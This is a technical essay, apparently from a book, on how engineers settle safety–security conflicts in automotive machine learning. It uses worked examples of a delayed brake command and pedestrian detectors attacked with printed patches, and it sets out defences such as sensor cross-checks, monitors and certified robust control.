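With conventional components, engineers can settle a measured conflict by giving one requirement priority, by reviewing the conflict together and escalating it to management, or by ranking both risks on a common scale. Pereira and colleagues suggest two ways to remove the conflict instead. In *constraint refinement*, the teams narrow when, where or how a requirement applies. In *system redefinition*, they change the components or operations so that the requirements no longer apply in the same place.

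### A late brake command and two imperfect detectors

Message authentication causes a typical conventional conflict. The security team wants every brake command to carry an authentication code, because without it an attacker with access to the car's network could forge commands. But computing and checking the code takes time, and the brakes have to respond quickly. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, gives a similar example, in which encryption delays a message longer than safety allows. *Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), a code of practice from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), adds that safety engineers may see encryption as one more function that can fail.

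Suppose a brake command must arrive within 50 milliseconds (ms) and takes 42 ms without the code and 54 ms with it. The code then makes the command 4 ms late, and a car at 70 km/h travels about 8 cm in that time.

For the detector, suppose the developers have trained two models and have no time to train a better one. The table shows how often each model misses a pedestrian in a single camera image, or frame:

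| | Misses in ordinary frames | Misses in attacked frames |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 70% |
| Model B | 3% | 35% |
| Limit | 2% | 40% |

Model A misses too many pedestrians under attack, and model B misses too many in ordinary driving, so neither passes. (All the figures for the brake command and the two models, here and below, are invented.)

### Safety first

The quickest way to settle a conflict is by a fixed priority, and in practice safety usually comes first. For the brake command, the team would leave out the authentication code to meet the 50 ms limit. But anyone who got into the network could then operate the brakes, which is itself a safety problem. Even for a conventional component, the rule works only if the lower-priority requirement has little to do with safety.

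Research on cars tends to put safety first in a weaker sense. Lisova and colleagues reviewed 33 papers from 2012 to 2017 that propose ways of analysing safety and security together. They classified 19 as aiming for both, and 14 as aiming for safety and treating security problems as one possible threat to it. None examined only how safety measures affect security. Six of the ten automotive papers put safety first, and cars were the only major field where most papers did so.

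An engineer who follows this approach would take a printed patch seriously because it can cause a collision. The approach helps a team decide which attacks to consider, but it doesn't determine how many ordinary misses to accept in return for resisting them.

IET describes an aviation case in which safety and security measures were meant to protect the same people. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that intruders could not force open, and the crew inside could override the access controls. In 2015 a suicidal co-pilot locked the captain out of an Airbus A320 and crashed the plane. New rules then required two crew members in the cockpit at all times, although pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft before with a second person present. Nobody seriously considered controlling the door remotely from the ground, because of concerns about the technology and cyber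 attacks. The rule "safety first" doesn't settle how strong the door should be, because a door strong enough to protect passengers from hijackers also prevents anyone from stopping a pilot who locks himself in.

The detector has the same problem, since both limits are meant to prevent the same collision. If the company chooses model A because the safety team wrote the 2% limit, it is ranking two causes of that collision by which department handles them.

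A defender of the priority rule could reasonably prefer model A because ordinary driving happens every day, while so far only researchers attack pedestrian detectors. But this reason depends on how often attacks happen, and it would no longer hold if adversarial patches became common. A team that relies on it must therefore estimate that frequency, which the priority rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

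### Joint review and escalation

In a joint review, the safety and security teams look for a design that satisfies both and escalate the conflict if they can't find one. The IET recommends that companies define in advance when to escalate a conflict and who then decides it. The company should make a conscious decision and justify the trade-off to whoever is legally responsible for the risk, and to the regulator if there is one. The IET also advises teams to treat a conflict between safety and security like one between two safety requirements, which engineers routinely settle.

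A review would probably settle the conflict over the brake command in an afternoon, and the only sacrifice would be the price of a dedicated chip. Reviewers might point out that such a chip can process the authentication code in 3 ms instead of 12, which brings the total to 45 ms. They might also notice that the messages already carry a checksum to detect accidental corruption. According to *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, an authentication code detects such corruption too, so the team could remove the checksum and save a little more time.

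Companies have organised such reviews in different ways. In *Safe and Secure Development*, von Wedel and Arndt (2018) reported that the car industry had no consensus on how to handle the links between safety and security. They thought a single joint process unreasonable because the two fields use such different methods, and proposed separate processes that the teams coordinate. Flachberger and Gerstinger, then security chief and safety manager at Frequentis, an Austrian supplier of control-room systems, give similar advice in *Security for safety-critical control rooms*. They advise many operators of air traffic, railway and shipping control rooms to keep separate departments, so that each subject gets enough attention, and to build new procedures for working together.

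Skoglund, Warg and Sangchoolie (*In Search of Synergies in a Multi-Concern Development Lifecycle*, 2018) studied how much work safety and security engineering can share. They took a positioning unit for a motorway autopilot through ISO 26262 and the first working draft of ISO/SAE 21434. In the design phases, they found little overlap in analysis, requirements or countermeasures. Encryption was the only measure they found that served both safety and security, since it keeps data secret and protects it from corruption. Working in parallel still made the analysis more complete, because it showed early that some safety requirements depended on security requirements. The teams could share much more in testing, including the simulators, the test hardware and the vehicle. The joint risk analysis lacked only a trade-off analysis, which would deal with conflicts.

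These findings come from modelling one development process at a high level, so they may not apply to other products. Still, they fit the detector quite well. Its conflict appears only when the developers test trained models, so the two teams would have nothing to decide in a joint review at the design stage. The review should happen during testing, when the teams could already be using the same equipment.

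It is harder to say whether joint reviews lead to better decisions. Lisova and colleagues found that many of the proposed methods lacked extensive evaluation. By their count, 15 of the 33 papers contained a case study, 12 a worked example, 5 only a sketch of the idea, and 1 an empirical study. Unsuccessful methods may also have gone unpublished. The recommendations from IET and Frequentis rest on professional experience, and Frequentis sells the kind of system it advises on.

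Suppose the detector's teams review the table of miss rates. They can check the tests and ask for another month of training. If that doesn't help, they escalate, and a director has to choose between the two models. The procedure gives the director the authority to choose but no reason to prefer either model. IET warns that many organisations consider the two risks together only at a level so senior that the people there may lack the technical competence to deal with them. The director would need to understand what the attack set contains and what a miss in a single frame means for a pedestrian, which few directors will know unless the two teams explain it.

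### One scale for both risks

A common scale could give the director a reason to choose. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) shows how the draft standard rated the damage from attacks on a car's headlamps. Losing the light unexpectedly at night was rated "major" for safety, and being unable to switch it on was rated "moderate". Because these safety ratings come from ISO 26262, the detector's two requirements have the same severity.

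The likelihoods would have to break the tie, and the two fields estimate them in different ways. The autopilot that Skoglund and colleagues analysed must only switch on when the car is on an approved road. When the safety analysis considered a failure of this rule, it gave the highest possible rating for severity, exposure and lack of control, and therefore ASIL D. The security analysis scored how hard an attack on the same rule would be:

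| What the attacker needs | Score |
|---|---|
| Time | 7 |
| Expertise | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 |
| Total | 24 |

A total of 24 meant the attack required a high level of ability, so the team rated it "unlikely" and assigned the second-highest security level. If someone published a ready-made tool for the attack, the total could fall to about 8.

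The total of 24 is also a measure of difficulty, which only partly determines how likely an attack is, since people don't attempt most easy crimes and a few go to great lengths to commit a difficult one. IET notes that even an attacker with a state's resources needs a motive. It considers past data unhelpful for predicting attacks and warns that risk matrices, which combine severity and likelihood in a grid, can be extremely misleading for security and have led to poor decisions. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* likewise argues that current numerical safety evaluations stop making sense once they include attacks, because attack probabilities are of a different order of magnitude from fault probabilities.

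As with the earlier pair of detectors, the choice between the two models depends on the share $p$ of frames that come from encounters with an attacker. Model B has the lower overall miss rate only if $p$ is above about 5.4%. If one frame in 10,000 involves an attack, model A misses about 1.01% of pedestrians and model B about 3.00%, so model A is clearly the better choice for people in general.

There are two objections to settling the matter this way. First, the share $p$ can depend on the choice of model, because a detector that an attacker can fool 70% of the time is a more attractive target than one that fails 35% of the time. Second, the average does not show who bears the risk. In any one frame, model A is twice as likely as the other model to miss a pedestrian whom an attacker has picked out, and its good performance on everyone else does not reduce that person's risk.

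Some methods use weights instead of an estimate of $p$. Lisova and colleagues describe one by Gu and colleagues, which gives each possible resolution of a conflict a weighted value. If the teams weight the detector's two miss rates equally, model B wins with the lower score, 19 against 35.5 for model A. Equal weights have the same effect as assuming that half of all frames are attacked. Model A wins only if the teams give attacks a weight below 5.4%, the same threshold as before. The teams are therefore still making an assumption about attackers, but the weights make it harder to notice.

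IET also suggests judging by severity alone when nobody can estimate the likelihood. This is sensible when a company has to decide which of many hazards to work on first, but for the detector it results in the same tie.

### Two lanes, two rules

Rewriting the requirements can make a choice between them unnecessary. For the bank's revolving door, a rule with one branch for fires and another for robberies would not have helped, since a guard often can't tell at first which is happening. Pereira and colleagues divided the two conflicting requirements by direction instead:

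- the guard must unlock the exit lane during an emergency;
- the system must never unlock the entry lane during an emergency.

They classify this as constraint refinement because they narrowed each requirement to one lane. However, the new requirements need two lanes that lock independently, so they recommend installing two separate doors. The refinement therefore depended on changing the system too. With only one door, the new requirements would be consistent but impossible to implement.

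*Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* resolves a similar conflict without new hardware. An emergency door must unlock when the fire detector goes off, and it must stay locked for anyone who has not identified themselves. These rules contradict each other when there is a fire and nobody has used a card or code. The proposed solution is to lock the door only if nobody has identified themselves *and* there is no fire, and a logic program can confirm that this removes the contradiction. But an intruder who sets off the fire detector can now walk in, because the new rule still puts safety ahead of security whenever the alarm is on.

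Control rooms use refinement too. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is a standard security measure, but it could shut out an air traffic controller during an emergency. Installing a security update can also invalidate the system's safety approval, so the operator has to choose between unapproved software and a known weakness. Flachberger and Gerstinger propose dividing the system into zones with different rules. Safety-critical functions go into an inner zone with no direct connection to other systems, and functions that need the internet go into an outer one. If a program inside the system tries to do something without permission, the system can only raise an alert, block the program after a grace period, or block it at once, depending on the zone. Flachberger and Gerstinger report no figures on how well this works.

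A grace period would also solve the problem with the brake command without a new chip. The car could start braking after 42 ms, so that a genuine command takes effect on time, and check the code during the next 12 ms. If the code were wrong, the car would release the brakes. A forged command would therefore operate the brakes for 12 ms, which hardly anyone would notice.

All these solutions rely on something the system can observe, such as the direction a person is walking, the state of an alarm or the validity of a code. The detector has no such signal. A company could add sensors or monitors, but if it keeps the same detector and only rewrites the requirements, it has to change the limits themselves.

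### A smaller attack set

The security team can make its requirement easier to meet by reducing the attack set. Suppose the 40% limit covers any printed patch of up to 30 × 30 cm. The developers test both models against smaller patches as well:

| Largest patch in the attack set | Model A misses | Model B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 cm | 70% | 35% |
| 20 × 20 cm | 52% | 26% |
| 15 × 15 cm | 38% | 19% |

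If the teams agree to consider only patches up to 15 × 15 cm, model A meets both limits, with 1% and 38%. This removes the conflict from the documents without any training.

On the road, a 30 × 30 cm patch still hides its wearer in 70% of frames. A print of that size fits on the back of an ordinary T-shirt and costs an attacker hardly any more than a smaller one. Attackers also choose their patch after the company has chosen its limit. If they learn the limit, or just try several sizes, they will use a patch that the requirement doesn't cover. Narrowing an attack set is therefore riskier than narrowing the conditions for ordinary driving, because the weather doesn't depend on what the specification leaves out.

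A smaller attack set sometimes describes the danger more accurately. Suppose the developers had computed the original attacks with colours that no printer can produce, and model A misses only 38% of pedestrians when they use real prints of up to 30 × 30 cm. The teams could then restrict the attack set to printable colours. They could also leave out changes to the image data on its way from the camera to the processor if authentication already protects that connection. Model A passes with the same 38% in both versions of the example, but only the restriction to real prints protects pedestrians as well as meeting the old requirement would have. The team would have to support this restriction with tests on real prints and repeat them if printing improved.

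### Frames and encounters

The limits could also count encounters instead of single frames, because a car doesn't need to recognise a pedestrian in every frame to stop in time. For example, the teams could define an encounter as ten frames, which is one second for SMIRK's camera, and count it as a pass if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least three of them.

If $m$ is the miss rate per frame and each frame fails independently of the others, the share of failed encounters is

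$$P(\text{fail}) = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k} (1-m)^k\, m^{10-k}.$$

For model B under attack, the miss rate per frame is $m = 0.35$ and the result is about 0.5%, which seems to mean only one failure in 200 encounters.

The formula is valid only if a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely, which is doubtful for a patch that stays on the same jacket. If a patch that works at all works for the entire encounter, model B fails 35% of attacked encounters. The results for both models are:

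| | If frames fail independently | If misses last the whole encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, ordinary driving | practically 0% | 1% |
| Model A, under attack | 38% | 70% |
| Model B, ordinary driving | practically 0% | 3% |
| Model B, under attack | 0.5% | 35% |

If the teams keep the old percentages, allowing failures in 2% of ordinary encounters and 40% of attacked ones, both models pass in the first column and there is no conflict, while in the second column both fail as before. The images and models are the same in both columns, so the teams could settle the dispute on paper by assuming that frames are independent.

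The true failure rate will usually lie between the columns, but the miss rate per frame isn't enough to determine where. For instance, a patch might work in every frame of 20% of attacked encounters, while in the other 80% the detector misses about 19% of frames at random. The average is still 35% per frame, but model B fails in about 20% of encounters. The failure rate could even exceed 35%. If every failed encounter had exactly eight misses and the others had none, the same average would mean failures in about 44% of encounters.

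To find the real figure, the team has to test complete encounters, for example by driving towards a dummy that wears different patches, and count the encounters in which the detector fails. If the limit were 1%, the team would need about 300 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting it. The testers would also have to look for patches that keep working as the car approaches, because a real attacker would want those.

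Ordinary misses can also persist, as the reflective clothing in the IIHS tests suggests, so the team shouldn't assume independence for the 2% limit either. But a limit on encounters is still an improvement if the team measures them directly, because it is closer to what matters to the pedestrian. Measuring encounters could show that a model with many scattered misses is safer than one with fewer misses in long runs. It may also show that the original conflict was either less or more serious than it looked.

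### What happens to the cases left out

A team can judge a rewritten requirement by listing the cases that only the old wording covered and asking what happens to people in those cases. With the brake command, a forged message operates the brakes for 12 ms and nobody gets hurt. In the bank, people who can't use the entry lane during a fire leave by the exit lane. The smaller attack set makes the requirement easier to meet, but a pedestrian with a large print on their back is in as much danger as before.

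Refinement can pass this test even for a learned component. Suppose most of model B's ordinary misses are pedestrians far away, and the rate falls from 3% to 1.8% if the teams count only those within 40 m instead of 50 m. Model B then meets the 2% limit, and it already meets the limit for attacks. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much distance the car needs. If it takes one second to confirm a pedestrian and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within

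$$v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 8}$$

metres, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. This gives about 26 m at 50 km/h and 43 m at 70 km/h. At the lower speed, the car doesn't need to detect anyone beyond 40 m, and the narrower limit costs nothing. At the higher speed, it would sometimes brake too late.

The company could therefore use the 40 m limit and offer emergency braking only up to 50 km/h. The car can measure its own speed, so this condition is as easy to check as the fire alarm. This removes the conflict at the speeds where the system operates, but drivers lose the protection at higher speeds. IET expects this kind of loss when two requirements can't be traded against each other, and notes that wider changes to a design may raise its cost or reduce what it can do.

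An engineer might find this too strict, because companies negotiate limits all the time and the 2% and 40% were probably compromises already. If the teams don't negotiate, the training team will settle the conflict by choosing how much weight to give attacked images, and nobody from safety or security may see that choice. A written limit for patches of up to 15 × 15 cm may be weak, but a colleague, a customer or a regulator can read it and object to it.

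This reply is largely right. A negotiated limit has an author and a reason, and people can challenge it, while hardly anyone outside the training team will ever look at a training setting. But later readers may see that a model has passed both limits and assume that nobody had to give anything up. The teams can prevent this by writing the result for the excluded cases next to the new limit. For model A, they would write that it misses 38% of pedestrians with patches of up to 15 × 15 cm, and 70% with patches of up to 30 × 30 cm.

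## Settling conflicts by adding independent layers

The company has to change the car to protect a pedestrian with a large print on their back, because a new limit in the specification won't protect them. One way to do this is *defence in depth*, in which several protections overlap so that the failure of one does not cause an accident.

*Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* proposes this as a general way to settle conflicts. The teams adopt one side's solution in the component and add a layer to make up for the other side's loss. Menon and Vidalis think both fields can accept this, because no system is completely safe or completely secure. A layer can remove the cause of a hazard, stop the cause from producing the hazard, make the hazard less likely to lead to an accident, or make the accident less severe. For the missed pedestrian, these could be, in order, adversarial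 training, a radar that triggers the brakes when the camera fails, a warning to the driver, and a bonnet that gives way on impact. Menon and Vidalis left a case study to future work, so they offered no evidence from a real conflict.

It also does not determine which side's solution to adopt. In the running example, model A misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary frames and 70% in attacked ones, while model B misses 3% and 35%. The limits are 2% and 40%. With model A, the additional layer has to catch at least 43% of the pedestrians that the model misses under attack. With model B, it has to catch at least a third of those missed in ordinary frames.

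Model B is probably the better starting point, even though the rule "safety first" would favour model A. Model B resists attacks better, and added layers are better at catching ordinary misses than at stopping attacks. The team can drive on ordinary roads and measure how often a radar detects the people that the camera misses, and next year's figure should be similar. How much a layer helps model A, however, depends on what attackers do once they know about it.

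### Splitting a requirement between two parts

ISO 26262 already has a procedure called ASIL decomposition for dividing a safety requirement between two parts of a system. Each part must be able to meet the requirement by itself, so the company may develop each one less rigorously. If ordinary quality management counts as 0 and ASILs A through D count as 1 through 4, the levels of the two parts must add up to the original level. For example, a company can split an ASIL D requirement into B and B, or into C and A.

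The parts must also be sufficiently independent, meaning that no single cause can disable both and a failure in one cannot spread to the other. Two computers that share a power supply would not qualify.

Decomposition is difficult for the braking system because there are two hazards, braking without cause and failing to brake for a pedestrian. Splitting the requirement to prevent the first between two channels means each must be able to veto the brake command, but splitting the requirement to prevent the second means each must be able to trigger it. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the radar's trigger conflicts with the camera's veto, so two channels cannot provide both kinds of protection at once.

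Decomposition determines only how carefully engineers must develop each part, so it also doesn't justify multiplying the parts' miss rates. Two networks on separate chips could pass an analysis of shared hardware faults and still miss the same crouching child because they were trained on the same images.

### Patterns that assume faults

Engineers usually build such arrangements from *architecture patterns*, which are standard solutions to recurring design problems. Dantas and Nigam (2021), in *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns*, describe patterns in a form a computer can process, including what each pattern assumes and how a safety pattern can affect security or the reverse. Their tool can recommend patterns for a design and identify new risks. They demonstrate it on a car's headlamps, not on a learned component, but two of their safety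 patterns illustrate what goes wrong when a component is learned.

In the *monitor-actuator* pattern, a monitor checks whether the main component's output is plausible and shuts the component down if it detects an error. Dantas and Nigam recommend the pattern only for ASIL A and B, because such checks detect only about 95% of failures. By the earlier ratings, a missed pedestrian is ASIL B and unwanted braking is ASIL C. The pattern would therefore be strong enough for a missed pedestrian, but shutting down a detector that has overlooked someone doesn't make the car brake. A shutdown could stop unwanted braking, but the pattern is too weak for an ASIL C hazard.

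The *dual self-checking pair* is meant for ASIL C and D. It has two pairs of identical components, and the second pair has a different design from the first. The system uses the first pair's outputs as long as they match exactly. If they differ, the second pair takes over, and if its outputs differ too, the system switches to a safe state.

This works well when a memory fault corrupts one component. But if the first pair is two copies of the same network, a printed patch affects both the same way. Both report an empty road, and because their outputs match, the second pair never takes over, even if its network, which is different, has detected the pedestrian.

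### Attackers choose which layers to defeat

The chance that two channels miss the same pedestrian is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{camera misses}) \times P(\text{radar misses, given that the camera missed}).$$

If the causes are unrelated, the second factor is the radar's usual miss rate. For example, if the camera misses 3% of pedestrians and the radar misses 20%, both sensors miss the same pedestrian only 0.6% of the time. This is why safety engineers value diversity, which means using different designs for the same task.

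An attacker who has defeated the camera can then attack the radar. In that case, the second factor depends on the attacker's skill and on whether one attack can affect both channels, and it may be close to 1. Menon and Vidalis note in their taxonomy that an attacker can undermine the protection from diversity because the threat is targeted rather than accidental. They add that a security breach can disable a backup system that exists only for redundancy.

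A new layer can also create a new weakness. Dantas and Nigam list the monitor in each of these safety patterns as a possible target. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe a case involving Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning. Its developers had added a list of trusted software to reduce false alarms. Outsiders extracted the list and used its contents to make malicious files pass as harmless.

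Diversity still helps if each channel requires a different kind of attack. A pattern on a jacket can change what a neural network detects in a camera image, but it hardly affects a radar echo. The driver is even more independent, since a patch that hides a pedestrian from the network doesn't hide them from a person. However, emergency braking is needed most when the driver isn't looking and so can't provide this check.

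The main options for the detector differ in how much new information they add:

| Layer | Inputs | Output | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar or lidar cross-check | Position, speed or shape of objects ahead | Agreement or disagreement with the camera | Reacts to harmless objects, or the attacker targets both sensors |
| Monitor for manipulated images | The camera image, often with the network's internal values | A flag on suspicious frames | Flags ordinary frames, or misses a pattern designed to evade it |
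| Accurate and robust model combined | The same camera image | One joint decision | One pattern fools both, or false alarms add up |
| Controller with certified limits | The range of values that perception could report under attack | A command that is safe for the whole range | The attack exceeds the limit, or the car becomes too cautious |

### Radar and lidar

The SMIRK braking system requires both its radar and its camera network to detect something before it brakes. This helps prevent unwanted braking, because a figure painted on the road produces no radar echo. It doesn't help with missed pedestrians, because an attacker only has to defeat the camera.

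The company could instead let the radar alone trigger the brakes whenever it tracks something solid in the car's path. The patch would no longer matter, but the car would brake unnecessarily more often, because metal objects such as manhole covers can also produce strong echoes. As a compromise, the car could warn the driver or brake gently when only the radar detects an obstacle, and brake fully when the camera confirms it. Lidar, which measures shapes with laser light, could help distinguish a person from a manhole cover, though researchers have attacked lidar as well.

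Engineers can also feed data from both sensors into one learned system, which is called sensor fusion. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes perception robust. They ran five published fusion models, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distances, on recordings from real roads. They manipulated either the camera images, in eight ways, or the radar data, in three. The camera manipulations included blur, the motion blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser, and distortion from an extra lens.

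Moderate camera manipulations caused severe errors in both tasks, even though the radar data was intact. The radar manipulations had smaller effects, especially on object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' heavy reliance on the detailed camera image, and to filters and weights that limit the influence of the much sparser radar data. A car with two independent sensors can therefore still depend almost entirely on one of them.

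The attackers in this study did not have access to the models and never attacked both sensors at once. An attacker who knew the system could probably do more damage. But the manipulations degraded large parts of the image, so the results may not apply to a small patch. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems estimate the reliability of each sensor separately and check whether the two agree. For the braking system, this suggestion supports keeping the radar's result separate until the final decision, so that the system can't learn to ignore it during training.

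### Printed attacks on commercial cars

Most attack experiments use networks that researchers can run on their own computers. A production car has other software around its network, which may act as a layer even if nobody intended it to. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, tested four car models from best-selling brands in the United States. It used printed attacks from earlier research that were supposed to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The attackers designed the prints using publicly available networks, without knowing the cars' software.

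Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public network and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, attacks on certain functions worked every time, including one for which the original paper had reported a success rate below 20%. The low average therefore understates the risk to someone driving an affected car.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low success rate. Once these commercial systems detect a sign, they commonly remember it until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants to fake one has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability $s$ at each of $n$ independent moments, then

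$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = s^n, \qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1 - (1-s)^n.$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $n = 10$, the attack hides the sign on 11% of approaches but makes a fake one appear on nearly all. (If the attack either works throughout an approach or not at all, both figures are 80%.) Using more detailed measures of the same effect, Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% hid signs at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the network.

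A braking system can't rely on a stored detection of a pedestrian in the same way, because pedestrians move. But Wang and colleagues note that ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for up to about three seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 42 m. A patch would then have to hide the pedestrian from the first frame in which they are recognisable. Tracking would also keep a false detection for longer, so it makes missed pedestrians less likely but unwanted braking more likely.

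### The cost of a monitor's false alarms

A monitor for manipulated images may compare the image, or the network's internal values, with what is normal for the training data. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why detecting unfamiliar inputs in this way is never perfect. Networks learn only the features they need for their task, so if a new object differs from the training data in other ways, the network's internal values may look normal. Engineers also can't verify before release that their test examples represent what the car will encounter. An attacker makes this worse by searching for differences that the monitor doesn't detect.

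A low false-alarm rate per frame can still be far too high on the road. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary frames and the camera delivers 30 frames a second. If every flagged frame counts as an alarm, the number of false alarms per hour is

$$0.001 \times 30 \times 3600 = 108.$$

Most alarms would be false even if attacks were fairly common. If one frame in 10,000 involved an attack and the monitor caught 90% of those, only about one alarm in 12 would be real.

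The team could require three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm, which would add a tenth of a second's delay. If false flags were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one in 9,000 hours of driving. But whatever triggers a false flag, such as a patterned billboard, usually stays in view. If each such object caused 30 false flags in a row, the 108 false flags an hour would come from three or four objects, and each object would still trigger an alarm.

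The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the car does after an alarm. If it brakes hard, even one per hour is too many. If it warns the driver, people will soon ignore the warning or switch it off. If it disables emergency braking, an attacker can turn it off by showing the camera any pattern that sets off the monitor. Dantas and Nigam describe a similar problem with security monitors in general, which may block valid messages.

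The team controls this trade-off through the monitor's threshold, the level of suspicion at which it flags a frame. Lowering it catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. The National Academies describe the same difficulty for detectors that check whether a vehicle is still within its permitted operating conditions, where engineers must find a setting that catches nearly all departures at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The threshold is much easier to change than a trained network, but the team must still decide how much ordinary performance to give up for protection against attackers.

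### Running an accurate and a robust model together

A false alarm does less harm if it only makes the car use a different model. Suppose the car normally relies on model A and switches to model B whenever the monitor flags a frame. Let $f$ be the share of ordinary frames that the monitor flags by mistake and $r$ the share of attacked frames that it catches. If the flags are unrelated to how difficult a frame is, the miss rates in per cent are:

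- in ordinary frames, $1(1-f) + 3f = 1 + 2f$;
- in attacked frames, $70(1-r) + 35r = 70 - 35r$.

The monitor can meet the limits of 2% and 40% if it wrongly flags no more than half of ordinary frames and catches at least 86% of attacked ones. The first condition is easy to meet, but the second is difficult because the attacker will look for a patch that both hides the pedestrian from model A and evades the monitor. If the monitor catches only half of such patches, the miss rate under attack is 52.5%. A proper test must therefore let the attacker optimise against the monitor and model A together.

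The team could also combine the two models by taking a weighted average of their confidence that there is a pedestrian. Suppose model A gives 0.90 for a distant pedestrian without a patch and model B gives 0.20. For a nearby pedestrian with a patch, A gives 0.05 and B gives 0.70. If the car needs an average of at least 0.5 to detect a pedestrian, model B's weight must be at most 57% for the first pedestrian and at least 69% for the second. No weight works for both, so the team must still choose between accuracy and robustness when it sets the weight.

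A simpler rule detects both pedestrians. The car counts a pedestrian as detected if *either* model reports one. In ordinary frames, the combination misses a pedestrian only if both models do, so it misses at most the 1% that model A misses. In attacked frames, one patch has to fool both models, and every patch that does so also fools model B. The combined miss rate therefore can't exceed model B's 35%. This meets both limits on missed pedestrians without a monitor, whether or not the models fail independently and even if the attacker knows both of them. (As always, 35% is only as reliable as the tests behind it.)

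Accepting a detection from either model increases false alarms. If each model reports a non-existent pedestrian in 0.08% of images, each meets SMIRK's limit of one per thousand, but together they produce false alarms in up to 0.16% of images, which may exceed the limit. It is also easier for an attacker to make the car brake for nothing, because fooling the weaker model is enough. If the team instead required both models to agree, false alarms would fall, but the combination would miss at least as many pedestrians as the worse model does in each condition, which is 3% in one and 70% in the other.

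The most promising arrangement may be to let either network confirm a pedestrian, but only when the radar has tracked an object in the car's path. An attacker could then hide a pedestrian only by defeating the radar or fooling both networks at once, and could fake one only with both a radar echo and a pattern that fools one of the networks. The radar could still fail to track a real pedestrian, so the team would have to test how often that happens before relying on it.

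### A controller that allows for perception errors

The layers described so far are all meant to correct the detector's answer. A controller can also choose commands that remain safe even if the answer is wrong, provided that someone can calculate how wrong it could be. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a car that uses camera images to estimate how slippery the road is. The controller uses the estimate to set the steering and the maximum safe speed, so an attacker who makes a snowy road look sunny can cause the car to drive dangerously fast.

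They protect the estimate with a technique called randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy version and takes the most common answer. A small manipulation can change the votes only so much, so a clear majority provides a guarantee. For noise with standard deviation $v$, the answer stays safe under any change to the image with a total size ($\ell_2$ norm) of up to

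$$\tau = \frac{v}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(P_a) - \Phi^{-1}(P_b)\Big),$$

where $P_a$ is the share of votes for the winning answer, $P_b$ is the share for the most common unsafe answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $v = 0.25$ and vote shares of 99% and 1%, $\tau$ is about 0.58.

Yang and colleagues count some incorrect classifications as safe. If it is raining, they allow the classifier to report snow, because the car then just drives more slowly than necessary, but they don't allow it to report sunshine.

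In images from the CARLA driving simulator, an attack reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 98.6% to 0% and raised the controller's instability from 0 to 200, on a scale where 0 is stable. With smoothing, the instability rose only to 6.36. Smoothing also reduced the instability under attack from 61.50 to 6.82 in one set of real road images and from 37.50 to 18.99 in another. A second version, which estimated the road's grip as a number instead of choosing a category, kept the instability at 0 in all three datasets and hardly reduced the speed.

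The guarantee also holds against attackers who know the defence, as long as they stay within the limit, but the limit is tiny. On the usual scale, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a total change of 0.58 is less than turning a single pixel from black to white. A patch changes thousands of pixels completely. For the second version, Yang and colleagues can prove stability for an attack of any chosen size, but larger attacks widen the range of possible road conditions and slow the car, in the extreme case to a stop.

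Another problem with applying this to pedestrians is that a pedestrian detector has no answer that is always safe, as "snow" is for road conditions. Missing a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily can both kill.

A self-driving car could still use the idea by limiting its speed. Suppose engineers could guarantee that the detector finds every pedestrian within 15 m, even under attack. With the reaction time and deceleration assumed earlier, the car can stop within that distance from about 34 km/h. If the guarantee covered 40 m, the car could drive at about 67 km/h. The loss of performance would then be longer journeys instead of missed pedestrians. This would be less useful for an emergency braking system, because the driver chooses the speed.

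### Does the car need a robust model at all?

The company could perhaps use only the accurate model and rely on the car's other layers for security. Raff and colleagues argue that this is the right choice for most companies that use machine learning. Besides being less accurate, a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train. Most companies also face few adversarial attacks and can often stop them by simpler means.

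They support this with a calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that a robust model loses, and $p$ the share of all inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that attacks have no additional effect on the robust one. Setting the expected costs of the two models equal then gives

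$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z.$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to $Ap = z$. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

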